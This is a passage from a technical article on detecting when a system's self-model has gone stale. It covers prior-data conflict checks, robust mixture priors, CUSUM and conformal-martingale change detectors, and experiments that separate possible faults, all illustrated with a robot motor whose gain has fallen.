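Strengthening the prior raises the estimate, while strengthening the likelihood lowers it. Kallioinen and colleagues treat such opposite movements as a sign of conflict between the two.

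The method uses importance sampling to avoid refitting the model. It weights each existing posterior draw by its prior density raised to the power α − 1. For α = 0.5, a draw with a gain of 0.85 gets about nine times the weight of a draw at 1.0, because its density under the old prior is much lower. The weighted average approximates the estimate under the weaker prior. To check sensitivity to the likelihood, the weights use the likelihood in place of the prior density. The approximation is poor if a few draws carry most of the weight, so Kallioinen and colleagues use a version that smooths the largest weights and flags unreliable results.

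To summarise the change, they measure the distance between the original and scaled posteriors on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculate how fast it grows per doubling of α. They suggest a warning at 0.05. For a standard normal posterior, that corresponds roughly to the mean moving by 0.3 standard deviations when α changes by a factor of two. The motor's estimate moves by 1.2 posterior standard deviations when α is halved and by 0.8 when it is doubled. The two sensitivities together suggest a diagnosis:

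| Sensitive to prior? | Sensitive to likelihood? | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The data dominate |
| Yes | Yes | Prior and data conflict |
| Yes | Little or none | The data are weak compared with the prior |

Weak data call for a different response than data that conflict with the prior. Suppose engineers expect a robot to fall once in 1,000 attempts, and it completes 100 attempts without falling. This result is consistent with their prior but adds little support for it, so they need to run more attempts rather than change the prior.

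In one case study, Kallioinen and colleagues predicted body fat from 13 simple measurements and gave every coefficient the same prior, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates looked reasonable, but the coefficient for wrist size had a prior sensitivity of 0.12 and a likelihood sensitivity of 0.09, while no other coefficient's prior sensitivity exceeded 0.03. Wrists vary much less than waists, so the wrist coefficient has to be larger to have the same effect, and the prior was pulling it toward zero. When they adjusted the priors for the spread of each measurement, the estimate moved from −1.45 to −1.86 and its prior sensitivity fell to zero. They changed the prior because they had intended it to have little influence on the result. They advise against repeatedly adjusting priors just to clear sensitivity warnings, and it may be right to keep a prior that is based on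 real knowledge.

Power-scaling can make a conflict look like weak data when the prior is very narrow, which matters for stale self-models in particular. Suppose long experience had narrowed the motor's prior to a standard deviation of 0.01. The estimate would then be 0.996, and halving or doubling α would move it by only 0.4 or 0.2 posterior standard deviations. The likelihood sensitivity could easily fall below the threshold, suggesting weak data, even though the conflict check gives a p-value of 0.00007. Similarly, when Kallioinen and colleagues increased the conflict step by step in a simulation, the likelihood sensitivity fell at the last step because the prior had started to dominate.

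The method also tests only small changes. Even with the original prior, all the estimates in the table are above 0.8, so the robot would choose the same gait every time. The choice changes only when α falls below 0.25. Power-scaling with α between 0.5 and 2 can detect that the motor's prior and readings conflict, but not that the conflict affects the decision.

### A mixture prior as insurance

An engineer can also build the doubt into the prior from the start. A robust mixture prior gives most of its weight to the old belief and the rest to a much wider one. For the motor, let the old prior have a weight of 0.9, and give 0.1 to a normal distribution with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Al-Labadi and Evans give the rule for updating the weight:

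New weight = ε × m_wide / [(1 − ε) × m_old + ε × m_wide]

Here m_wide and m_old are the prior predictive densities of the data under each component. An average of 0.6 over four readings has a density of 0.575 under the wide component and 0.0059 under the old prior, a ratio of 97, so the wide component's weight rises from 10% to about 92%. The wide component alone gives an estimated gain of 0.615. Averaging this with the old prior's 0.92, using the new weights, gives 0.64, and the robot changes gait. The posterior standard deviation is 0.13, almost three times what it was with the old prior alone, so a conflict no longer makes the robot more certain.

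The response is also fast. If every reading is 0.6, the estimate falls to 0.92, 0.81, 0.70 and 0.64 over the first four readings. The robot changes gait after the third, whereas with the old prior alone it would need 17 readings.

This protection reduces accuracy somewhat when nothing has changed. For a healthy motor with a gain of exactly 1.0, the typical (root-mean-square) error after four readings rises from 0.020 to 0.029, because the mixture gives unlucky readings more weight. Using only the wide component would raise it to 0.096. With the mixture, noise would also push the estimate below 0.8 in about seven of every 10,000 batches of four readings, causing a needless change of gait.

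Making the second component wider doesn't always improve the protection. With a standard deviation of 5, it would spread most of its probability over impossible gains. Its weight would then rise to only 60%, and the estimate would be 0.73. The same effect appears in an example by Al-Labadi and Evans, where the alternative prior's advantage at first grows with its variance but falls from 58 to 44 as the variance rises from 50 to 100.

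A robot that uses yesterday's posterior as today's prior should also add a fresh wide component each time. Each update narrows both components, and after 1,000 readings of a healthy motor the wide one has a standard deviation of only 0.006. It then gives a gain of 0.6 no more probability than the old prior does. With a fresh wide component, four readings of 0.6 bring the estimate down to 0.62, even after long experience has narrowed the old prior to a standard deviation of 0.01.

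### Even the most robust inferences depend on the prior under conflict

A better way of drawing conclusions might make it unnecessary to measure their dependence on the prior. Al-Labadi and Evans examined inferences based on the relative belief ratio, which is the posterior density of a value divided by its prior density. A ratio above 1 means the data have made that value more plausible, and the best estimate is the value with the highest ratio. For the motor, that value is 0.6 whatever prior the robot started with, because dividing by the prior cancels it out.

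To express uncertainty, they build a region by adding the values with the highest ratios until it has the desired posterior probability. They proved that if this probability is at least one half, no other region with the same probability is less sensitive to contamination of the prior. For the motor, the usual 95% interval after four readings of 0.6 runs from 0.83 to 1.01, and with ε at 0.1 its probability could be anything from 1% to 99%. With the same ε, the relative belief region has a probability between 92% and 99.9%, but it runs from 0.21 to 0.99, which is too wide to settle the choice of gait.

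Being the least sensitive option doesn't make a method insensitive. When someone contaminates the prior, the relative belief ratio changes as follows:

New ratio = old ratio / (1 − ε + ε × m_q / m_old)

The term m_q / m_old compares how well the contamination and the old prior predicted the data. Its largest possible value equals the highest relative belief ratio, which is 673 for the damaged motor. A 10% contamination can therefore reduce the ratio for a gain of 0.6 from 673 to about 10. If the readings had averaged 1.0, the largest value would be 1.1, and a 10% contamination could change the ratio for a gain of 1.0 by at most about 11%.

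Al-Labadi and Evans found the same pattern with simulated data. They used 20 readings with a noise variance of 1 and a prior with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1. When the readings averaged 0.26, the conflict p-value was 0.81 and the worst-case factor was 4.7. When they averaged 4.09, the p-value was 0.0005 and the factor was 2,097. The factor grows because its denominator is the prior predictive density of the data, which a conflict makes small. For the same reason, a very high relative belief ratio can be a symptom of conflict and shouldn't count as strong evidence by itself.

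The sensitivity can be confined to one part of a model. Another simulation used separate priors for the mean and the noise variance, with data whose variance was far larger than expected. The worst-case factor was 40,485 for the prior on the variance but only 4.6 for the prior on the mean. If a robot's sensor has become noisier while its motor still works, analyzing each prior separately can show that only the belief about the noise needs urgent attention.

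### When to act on an alarm

The engineer finds the best action at each end of the range. If the best action is the same at both ends, the robot can continue, and the engineer records the mismatch. If it differs, the decision depends on a prior that may be out of date, and the engineer should act on the alarm.

With ε at 0.1 and any contamination allowed, four readings averaging 0.6 give estimates from 0.45 to 0.92. The alarm matters here because the robot should use the gait that hardly uses the motor if the true value is near the low end, and the other gait if it is near the high end. With sixteen readings averaging 0.85, the conflict check gives a p-value of 0.03, but the estimates range only from 0.87 to 0.93. The prior is probably somewhat wrong, but the robot should still use the same gait across that range.

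The table shows how often the engineer would act under this rule and under a rule of acting whenever the conflict p-value is below 0.05.

| True gain | 4 readings, p below 0.05 | 4 readings, decision rule | 16 readings, p below 0.05 | 16 readings, decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no change) | 3% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| 0.85 (harmless) | 24% | 15% | 59% | 24% |
| 0.75 (harmful) | 62% | 49% | 99% | 90% |
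| 0.6 (harmful) | 96% | 93% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The rule ignores many more harmless changes, especially with 16 readings, but it also misses some harmful ones. For this motor, using it is equivalent to lowering the p-value threshold to 0.024 with four readings and 0.009 with 16. The rule's advantage is that its threshold follows from the decision and adjusts to the amount of data.

Comparing the two ends is enough here because the reward is proportional to the gain, so an action that is best at both ends is also best for every estimate between them. When the penalties are lopsided, as in the minigolf simulation, the engineer should calculate the range of the difference in expected reward between the planned action and each alternative. If an action could destroy the robot, the engineer should compare the highest probability of failure in the set with the safety limit.

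### Is the set of priors just another prior?

Someone has to choose ε and the class of contaminations, so a sceptic could say that the engineer has only replaced one assumption with another. The motor supports this objection. The same four readings justify acting under some of the sets above but not others:

| Set of priors | Estimated gain | Do the ends favour different gaits? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% contamination, any distribution | 0.45 to 0.92 | Yes |
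| 10% contamination, symmetric with one peak | 0.62 to 0.92 | Yes |
| 10% contamination, narrow normal | 0.916 to 0.922 | No |
| Varying mean, fixed strength | 0.88 to 0.96 | No |
| Varying mean and strength | 0.67 to 0.96 | Yes |
| Power-scaling, α from 0.5 to 2 | 0.87 to 0.96 | No |

In each set that misses the problem, every prior still lets the old experience outweigh four new readings. An engineer can check for this defect before deployment by simulating the smallest harmful change and confirming that the range crosses the decision threshold. At the other extreme, Pericchi's distinction between two uses of a set helps. In a sensitivity analysis, every prior in the set should be reasonable on its own, whereas in the other use only the set as a whole has to be. The standard for sensitivity analysis rules out a contamination that puts all its probability on a gain of 0.40.

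The engineer can also avoid choosing ε in advance by calculating the value at which the decision changes. With the wide component from the mixture prior, four readings of 0.6 change the robot's gait if ε is above about 0.7%. The engineer then only has to judge whether the chance of a change since the last check was higher than that, which maintenance records may show. If such changes occur in one period out of 1,000, the robot needs six readings instead of four. If ε is 10%, it needs three. A hundredfold disagreement about ε therefore changes the number of readings needed by three, while leaving out the wide component adds 14.

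The set of priors can also be tested against data. Wang and colleagues use density ratio classes, sets that contain every prior whose curve, after rescaling, fits between a lower and an upper curve. The area under the upper curve divided by the area under the lower one measures the size of the set. If the lower curve for the motor has the shape of the old prior and the upper curve has the shape of the wide component, the ratio must be at least 10 to keep the curves from crossing. Starting from 10, four readings averaging 1.0 reduce the ratio to 2.2, while four averaging 0.6 increase it to 970. Wang and colleagues use this ratio as the test statistic to check whether the data conflict with the whole set.

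None of these sets allows for a wrong likelihood, and Pericchi considers errors in the likelihood typically more important than errors in the prior. The mixture prior would also give an estimate of 0.64 for the slipping gear whose readings average 0.6, so the engineer should still check the likelihood first.

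## Catching a change while the system is running

A conflict check tests a single batch of readings, but a working robot gets new readings all the time. Its engineers want an alarm soon after a change, but few false alarms. Sequential methods make the trade-off between these goals explicit. Lowering the alarm threshold shortens the detection delay (the number of readings between a change and its alarm) but makes false alarms more frequent.

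### Why repeating a one-off test fails

If a healthy robot runs a test with a 5% threshold on 14 separate batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. After 100 batches it is 99.4%. Testing the average of all readings so far makes this chance grow more slowly, to about 19% after ten tests and 37% after 100, but a false alarm is still certain eventually.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of planned tests. If the robot tests 1,000 readings one at a time, each needs a p-value below 0.00005 to trigger an alarm. With the old gain known to be 1.0 and the usual noise of 0.2, a low reading would have to be below 0.19. A motor whose gain has fallen to 0.6 produces a reading that low about once every 50 readings, so an alarm would take a long time.

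A fixed threshold can cause many false alarms when batches are small. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring in which every daily batch came from the same data as the reference set. The population stability index, a common industry measure of how much two histograms differ, raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records per batch, but on an average of only 1.6 days with 200. Its usual threshold is 0.2 whatever the batch size, but with ten histogram bins, noise alone gives an average index of about 0.18 for 50 records and 0.045 for 200. Singh also reports that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced the false alarms of three other tests, but the detailed results list identical counts with and without it.

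### CUSUM

The statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, in 1954. It adds up the evidence from successive readings. The evidence from one reading is its log-likelihood ratio, the natural logarithm of how much more probable the reading is after the change than before it. The unit is the nat, and 2 nats means about 7.4 times as probable. For a fall in gain from 1.0 to 0.6:

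Evidence = ln[p(reading | 0.6) / p(reading | 1.0)] = 8 − 10 × reading

A reading of 0.6 adds 2 nats, a reading of 0.8 adds nothing, and a reading of 1.0 subtracts 2. CUSUM keeps a running total that can't go below zero:

New total = max(0, old total + evidence)

Without the reset at zero, 1,000 healthy readings would take the total to about −2,000, and it would take another 1,000 readings from a damaged motor to bring it back to zero. With the reset, a healthy reading of 1.1 leaves the total at zero. If the next four readings are 0.7, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4, the total goes to 1, 4, 4 and 8. A threshold of ln 1000, or 6.9, triggers an alarm at the fourth reading.

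The average evidence per reading after the change is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions. For the motor it is (fall in gain)² / (2 × 0.2²), which is 2 nats for a fall to 0.6 and 0.125 for a fall to 0.9. CUSUM tuned to the right change reaches 6.9 after about 3.5 readings for the fall to 0.6 and about 55 for the fall to 0.9, though the true average for the fall to 0.6 is slightly above four.

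The same threshold limits false alarms. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain that with a threshold of *b*, the average run length (the mean number of readings before a false alarm) is at least e^*b*. A threshold of ln 1000 therefore guarantees an average of at least 1,000 readings. A standard approximation puts the actual average for the motor higher, at about 5,000.

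| Guaranteed average run length | Threshold (nats) | Delay, fall to 0.6 | Delay, fall to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 readings | 6.9 | 3.5 readings | 55 readings |
| 1 million readings | 13.8 | 6.9 readings | 111 readings |
| 1 billion readings | 20.7 | 10.4 readings | 166 readings |

Raising the guarantee from 1,000 readings to a billion, or from ten seconds to almost four months at 100 readings a second, only triples the delay. Xie and colleagues report that CUSUM's worst-case average delay approaches the theoretical minimum when false alarms must be rare, so no method can do much better in that case. At the same actual rate of false alarms, a Shewhart chart, which tests each reading by itself, would take about 16 readings to detect the fall to 0.6, compared with four for CUSUM.

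These figures depend on knowing the old gain exactly. If the healthy gain is really 0.95, one standard deviation below the mean of the robot's old prior, the average run length falls from about 5,000 to 900 for a CUSUM tuned to 0.6, and from about 14,000 to 220 for one tuned to 0.9. The readings also have to be independent. If a slow sensor reports every value twice, CUSUM counts the evidence twice, and the guarantee falls from 1,000 readings to about 63. Xie and colleagues describe a version for dependent data that calculates each reading's likelihood given the earlier ones.

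### When the size of the change is unknown

An engineer rarely knows how far the gain will fall. A CUSUM tuned to 0.6 would take about 190 readings to raise an alarm after a fall to 0.9, because the average reading then subtracts 1 nat from the running sum, and only a run of unusually low readings can bring the sum up to the threshold. Tuning to the smaller change is safer, since a CUSUM tuned to 0.9 detects a fall to 0.6 in about eight readings.

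The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) avoids the choice. For every possible time of the change, it finds the new gain that best fits the readings since then:

Evidence = *n* × (average of the last *n* readings − 1.0)² / (2 × noise variance)

The GLR statistic is the largest value over all *n*. Four readings averaging 0.6 give 8 nats, and 55 averaging 0.9 give 6.9, the same values the engineer would get if the new gain were known. The statistic also detects increases in gain, such as when a mechanic replaces a worn motor.

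But picking the best-fitting gain and starting time makes noise from a healthy motor look more like a change. The e^*b* guarantee no longer applies, so the engineer has to set a higher threshold using simulations or an approximation. The statistic also generally lacks a simple running update like CUSUM's. A common solution is to consider only recent starting times, but the window must be long enough to detect the smallest change of interest. With a window of 20 readings, a fall in gain to 0.9 produces an average of only 2.5 nats of evidence.

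### Bayesian online changepoint detection

A robot can also calculate the probability that something has changed. Adams and MacKay, in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007), track the run length, the number of readings since the last change. With each new reading, the run length either grows by one or drops to zero. The hazard, H, is the prior probability of a change at each step. For every possible run length *r*, the method calculates:

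P(run grows to *r* + 1) ∝ P(run was *r*) × p(new reading | last *r* readings) × (1 − H)

P(run drops to 0) ∝ H × sum over *r* of [P(run was *r*) × p(new reading | last *r* readings)]

It then rescales the results so they add up to one. A run length of zero always has probability H, because it means the next reading will be the first after a change. Evidence for a recent change appears in the probabilities of short runs that have already begun.

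Suppose H is 1 in 1,000, and the robot's belief about the gain after a change is a normal distribution with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. After a long healthy run, four readings of 0.6 bring the probability of a change within the last ten readings to about 40%. A fifth raises it to 81% and a sixth to 96%. If the robot knew that the gain after a change would be 0.6, the probability would reach 80% after four readings and 97% after five, about one reading sooner.

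This method also revises the self-model. As *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021) explains, the forecast is an average over run lengths, weighted by their probabilities. Once a short run becomes likely, old readings lose their influence. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) uses the same recursion to choose actions when rewards can change suddenly.

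The list of run lengths grows with every reading. *Online Changepoint Detection on a Budget* (2022) describes the usual remedy of discarding run lengths whose combined probability is tiny. The calculated probabilities depend on the accuracy of the hazard, H, and the noise model, but a rough hazard is often sufficient. Dividing H by ten raises the evidence needed to detect a change by 2.3 nats, which takes little more than one extra reading for a fall to 0.6 but about 18 for a fall to 0.9.

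### Betting that something has changed

Conformal test martingales don't need a formula for the noise. They rank each new reading against reference readings, and the conformal p-value, *p*, is the share of the reference that lies below it. If nothing has changed, *p* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of wealth and bets on the next rank:

New wealth = old wealth × [1 + ε × (*p* − 0.5)]

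The gambler chooses ε, between −2 and 2, before seeing the reading. If nothing has changed, *p* averages 0.5 and no strategy raises the expected wealth. The chance that the wealth ever reaches *c* is then at most 1/*c*, by an inequality Jean Ville proved in 1939. With a threshold of 100, for instance, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, as *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes for its free software.

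After the motor's gain falls to 0.6, *p* averages about 0.08. A gambler who always bets as much as possible on low ranks gains about 0.6 nats per reading and turns 1 unit into 20 in about five readings. CUSUM gains 2 nats per reading because it also uses how far each reading is from the reference. For a fall to 0.9, the difference is small: roughly 0.1 nats for the gambler and 0.125 for CUSUM. A real gambler has to learn which way to bet, which takes more readings.

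The starting time also matters. *E-detectors* (2022), by Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, presents a general framework for detectors that restart. One version adds a new gambler with one unit of money at every reading and raises an alarm when the gamblers' combined wealth reaches *c*. This guarantees an average of at least *c* readings before a false alarm. If all the gamblers instead share a single unit, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1/*c*.

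A change detector can guarantee a long average run length, which is the average time before a false alarm, or it can limit the probability of ever raising one. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) point out in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that a detector with a finite average run length is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. The average can also be high despite many early false alarms if the other runs last long enough. An average run length makes sense if an alarm leads to a two-minute inspection, but if an alarm grounds a fleet of drones, limiting the probability of ever raising a false one may be worth the extra delay in detecting a real change.

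### Drift that continual updating absorbs

A self-model that keeps learning can follow slow wear so closely that its errors stay small. Suppose wear lowers the motor's true gain by 0.001 between readings, and after each reading the robot moves its estimate of the gain 5% of the way towards that reading. The estimate lags the true gain by only 0.001/0.05 = 0.02. After 400 readings the gain has fallen from 1.0 to 0.6, but the average residual has never exceeded a tenth of the noise. The estimate is nearly right, but nobody has learned that the motor is failing, and any speed limit or safety margin based on the old gain is out of date.

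If a self-model keeps updating while the system drifts, it can absorb the drift, and its error stays flat. A frozen copy of the self-model, like the saved prior in a conflict check, reveals the drift because its error grows as the system changes.

Conformal martingales have the same problem if they add every new reading to the reference set. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) calls this "test-time contamination". With 100 healthy readings in the reference set, the damaged motor's *p* averages 0.08 at first. The average rises to 0.29 after 100 damaged readings are added and to 0.46 after 900, which is hard to tell from the healthy value of 0.5.

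If the reference set is frozen and its 100 readings happen to be slightly high, a healthy motor will keep ranking slightly low, and a gambler can profit from this forever. Shaer and colleagues therefore charge a fee on every bet to cover the possible bias. With their settings, the test cannot detect falls in the motor's gain of less than about 0.03 with 1,000 reference readings, or less than about 0.09 with 100, so detecting small changes requires a large reference set.

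The correction also has a 10% chance of being too small for the reference set in use. The 5% limit on false alarms applies only when the correction is large enough, so the overall limit is 14.5%. Kuang and Xia (2026) avoid this in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* by calculating the exact distribution of the next rank given all the earlier ones. Their 5% limit already accounts for random variation in the reference set.

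### Faults that feedback hides

Feedback control can hide a fault, as it did in the drones with 10% propeller damage. Suppose a drone needs one unit of thrust from a motor whose gain drops to 0.6. The thrust falls 0.4 short, and the controller raises its command until the shortfall is gone. If each step halves the shortfall, a CUSUM on the delivered thrust gains 2 nats on average at the first step and nothing at the second, then starts to fall, so it never gets near the alarm threshold of 6.9.

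Because of the fault, the controller now has to command 1.67 units of thrust to get 1, so an engineer should look for normal output that requires unusually large commands. The self-model's prediction error also reveals the fault if the prediction uses the actual command. A self-model that still uses a gain of 1.0 predicts 1.67 units of thrust, but the drone measures 1. With the same sensor noise, each reading then gives about 5.6 nats of evidence instead of 2, so the controller's compensation makes the fault easier to detect.

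A monitor that checks only the output may give no warning until the controller can no longer compensate. With a gain of 0.6, a motor that accepts commands of up to 1.5 units can deliver at most 0.9. The shortfall then becomes permanent, and the drone has no thrust left to counter a gust of wind.

### Damage that a cautious system never tests

The amount of evidence each reading gives about a motor depends on how hard the robot uses it. If the noise stays at 0.2 and the gain falls to 0.6, each reading gives 2 × (command)² nats. That is 2 nats at a full command of 1, but only 0.02 nats at a tenth of that command, where CUSUM would need about 345 readings to detect the fall.

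Acting cautiously after the first signs of a change can delay its detection. If a safety filter reacts to the first few strange readings by halving the commands, each reading provides a quarter as much evidence, and the delay before the alarm rises from 3.5 readings to about 14. A system can take even longer to notice that a fault has been repaired. A robot that has learned to avoid a weak motor may keep avoiding it after a mechanic has replaced it, because the robot never tries the new one.

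A CUSUM total can stay near zero because the motor is healthy or because it is idle. To tell which, an engineer can record how much evidence a harmful change would have produced by adding up 2 × (command)² since the last check. If the sum is well below 6.9, the lack of an alarm is weak evidence that the motor is healthy. The robot can then repeat the baseline routine that moves every joint, if it is safe.

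### False alarms and delays in recent tests

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) introduces PITMonitor, a betting method that tracks where each outcome falls within a machine-learning model's forecast distribution. Farran compared it with seven standard detectors at their default settings, on 10,000 simulated streams that changed after 2,500 observations. The table includes four of the seven, and its delays cover only streams with no earlier false alarm.

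| Detector | Streams with a false alarm | Delay, sudden change | Delay, gradual change | Delay, change spreading from a small region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 60 | 168 | 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 405 | 666 | 2,050 |
| Page-Hinkley | 99.6% | 1 | 6 | 70 |

ADWIN, which compares averages over a window of adjustable length, had fewer false alarms and shorter delays than PITMonitor. But Farran notes that its guarantee covers only a single window, so false alarms could accumulate in a longer run. The result for Page-Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, is probably due to a default threshold that doesn't suit the size of these errors.

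The stronger guarantee on false alarms can add fairly little delay in detecting a change. In *WATCH* (2025), Prinster, Han and colleagues monitored neural networks on three real datasets with artificial changes. With at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, conformal martingales took an average of 115 to 192 observations to detect a change. Versions that restart, set to average at least 20,000 observations before a false alarm, took 102 to 157. A method from Podkopaev and Ramdas's *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), which tracks the model's errors directly, took 475 to 813 at the same 1% limit.

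After a long healthy period, many betting methods are slow to detect a change, because the gambler loses a little wealth on every needless bet and has to win it back. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) found in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* that the median delay of Shaer and colleagues' method was 24 observations when the change came at the start and 216 when it came after 4,000 healthy observations. Liu and colleagues divide the starting wealth among gamblers who begin at different times, so those who haven't started yet lose nothing. In a test where an image classifier processed 8,000 clean pictures before corrupted ones arrived, the new method's median delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for the older one.

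Liu and colleagues prove that if the chance of ever raising a false alarm must stay below a fixed limit, the detection delay must grow at least with the logarithm of the length of the healthy period. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that the delay of standard conformal martingales can grow in direct proportion to that length, and they present a restarting method that achieves the logarithmic rate. If the guarantee is instead on average run length, their method's delay approaches the same limit as CUSUM's, ln(run length) divided by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, without needing the distribution before or after the change. This result is for long runs, and a detector that has to learn both distributions could be much slower on a robot's first few thousand readings.

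Even a fast detector misses changes that its score doesn't reflect. Kuang and Xia found that the method of Shaer and colleagues had almost no chance of detecting changes that widened or narrowed the data symmetrically. A slipping gear that gives readings of 1.4, 0.6, 1.4 and 0.6 causes this kind of change, because the average rank of the readings is still close to 0.5. Kuang and Xia add a second gambler who bets on whether readings fall near the middle or the edges of the reference. If the two gamblers start with equal shares of the wealth, the log of their combined wealth is at most ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, lower than if the better one had started with all of it.

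A monitor can also be too sensitive to changes that don't matter. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) presents an alarm that responds to a system's misses instead of its raw scores. When the scores shifted but every miss stayed the same, this alarm went off in 0.3% of simulated streams, while a conformal martingale went off in 96.9%. In another of the paper's tests, a smaller language model replaced the original. With thresholds calibrated on the old model's scores, the miss rate rose to 15.4%, above the 10% target. With thresholds recalibrated on the new model, it was 8.9%.

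Another way to ignore harmless changes is to define a tolerance in advance. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) tests whether an environment still fits a model that allows a stated amount of variation. The tests covered 148 cases, 90 with no change and 58 with a change inside the tolerance, with 300 simulated runs each. In every case, the share of runs with a false alarm stayed below the chosen limit. For the motor, an engineer could allow any gain above 0.8, since smaller losses don't affect the choice of gait.

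The guarantee usually covers only the time until the first alarm. The engineer then resets the monitor, and may record a new reference set, and a new guarantee begins. *What Changed?* (2026) notes that a lifetime limit on false alarms requires dividing the allowance among the successive periods. A total of 5% could be split into 2.5% for the first period, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous share for each later one. Each halving raises the threshold by 0.7 nats. With the likelihood ratios used for the motor, that delays detection of a fall to 0.6 by about a third of a reading, and of a fall to 0.9 by five or six readings.

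## Finding out what changed

An alarm shows that predictions and observations no longer match, but not why. Attribution means deciding between the possible explanations. Suppose a robot commands a leg joint to turn at a speed of 1.0, and the joint's angle sensor indicates a speed of only 0.6. The motor may have weakened, the sensor may register only 60% of the movement, or mud may be slowing the leg.

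The self-model may also have been wrong about this command from the start. An engineer can check the nominal recordings to see how the healthy robot responded to the same command. If the speed was 0.6 then too, the robot probably hasn't changed, and the model needs more training on that command.

### Choosing actions that separate the explanations

Repeating the action won't help, because the weak motor, the faulty sensor and the mud would all produce a reading of 0.6. The robot needs an action whose result depends on which one is the cause.

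| Explanation | Speed, leg on the ground | Speed, leg lifted | Angle at a mechanical stop at 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor at 60% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 90° |
| Sensor registers 60% of movement | 0.6 | 0.6 | 54° |
| Mud | 0.6 | 1.0 | 90° |

Lifting the leg tests for mud. With the usual noise of 0.2, each reading in the air gives 2 nats of evidence on average, so four readings shift the odds by a factor of about 3,000. Turning the joint until it hits the stop helps distinguish a motor fault from a sensor fault, because the engineer knows the true angle there. A weak motor takes longer to reach the stop, but the sensor still shows 90°.

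Bongard, Zykov and Lipson automated this kind of choice in their four-legged robot, which had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors. The robot performed a random action, recorded how its body tilted, and generated 15 candidate self-models to explain the recording. Each was a simulated body with its own limb sizes and arrangement. The robot then searched for the action for which the candidates' predicted tilt readings differed most, performed it, and revised the candidates to fit all the data so far. After 16 actions, it kept the most accurate candidate.

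They compared this with two simpler methods that used random actions. All three had the same number of physical actions and roughly the same amount of computing. Each ran 30 times before and 30 times after the damage, which shortened one leg to 9.7 cm.

| Method | Runs that found the right body arrangement, before damage | Average error in the damaged leg's length |
|---|---|---|
| 16 random actions, then modelling | 7 of 30 | 5.60 cm |
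| Random actions alternating with modelling | 8 of 30 | 4.55 cm |
| Actions chosen for disagreement, alternating with modelling | 13 of 30 | 2.17 cm |

The difference between 8 and 13 successes could easily be due to chance. The errors in leg length are much stronger evidence, because their standard deviation across runs was only 0.55 cm with chosen actions and about 3 cm with random ones. Alternating between acting and modelling made little difference by itself, so the benefit came mainly from the choice of actions.

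A robot can't measure the true error of its self-model, but it can measure how much its candidate models still disagree. Across the 30 runs before the damage, the rank correlation between this disagreement and the true error was 0.425. Low disagreement is therefore a reasonable basis for picking the best of many runs, but weak evidence that any particular model is right. Disagreement is more useful for finding out what changed than for detecting damage, because these candidates represent different bodies and fit data from the robot's current body.

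After the damage, the experimenters fixed the arrangement of the limbs to the one the robot had already inferred, so the candidate models could differ only in limb size. This limited the search to the kind of change that had occurred. If a motor had weakened instead, the search could only have accounted for it with a limb of the wrong length.

### When the normal commands reveal nothing

*Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian, 2025) studies the same problem for a list of possible faults. In its simplest example, a system has two inputs, and a fault halves the effect of the second. If the controller uses only the first input, the predictions for the healthy and faulty systems are identical, so no amount of data can tell them apart.

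Their method chooses each input by how far it would separate the measurements predicted for different faults, relative to the noise. It combines the distances between pairs of faults with a geometric mean, which uses their product. Suppose one input separates three pairs by 9, 0 and 0, and another separates each pair by 2. The first input has the higher ordinary average, 3 against 2, even though it leaves two pairs indistinguishable. The second has the higher geometric mean, 2 against 0, so the method prefers it.

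Kong and colleagues tested this on a simulated satellite at Mars, where a fault could weaken the turning force about one of three axes. With inputs from an ordinary attitude controller, identification failed in more than 45% of trials, even when the method used a long stretch of data. With chosen inputs, the failure rate fell rapidly as the stretch grew longer. Halving the permitted size of the inputs worsened the results.

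If the true fault isn't on the list, Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among the listed faults, so the one that fits least badly can end up with nearly all of it. Kong and colleagues therefore reject any fault whose predictions fit the measurements too poorly, and let the method return no answer. In a simulation of two leaking water tanks, the true fault was missing from the list in 20% of trials. Without the rejection step, the failure rate settled at 20%, as expected if the method misnames every unlisted fault. The full method, which also resets the probabilities to equal values whenever it rejects every fault, brought the rate close to zero.

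The most informative action may still be a bad choice. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) points out that such an action can conflict with the robot's task, such as following a planned path. It may also be dangerous for a damaged robot. Spacecraft engineers have the same concern, since a test manoeuvre can lead to a collision. *Bayesian Active Sensing for Fault Estimation with Belief Space Tree Search* (2023) plans inputs that reveal sensor and actuator failures at the same time, and a successor, s-FEAST, adds collision avoidance. Caltech's *New approach to autonomous vehicle safety* reports successful experiments with s-FEAST on a spacecraft simulator and a ground vehicle.

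### Running the self-model backwards

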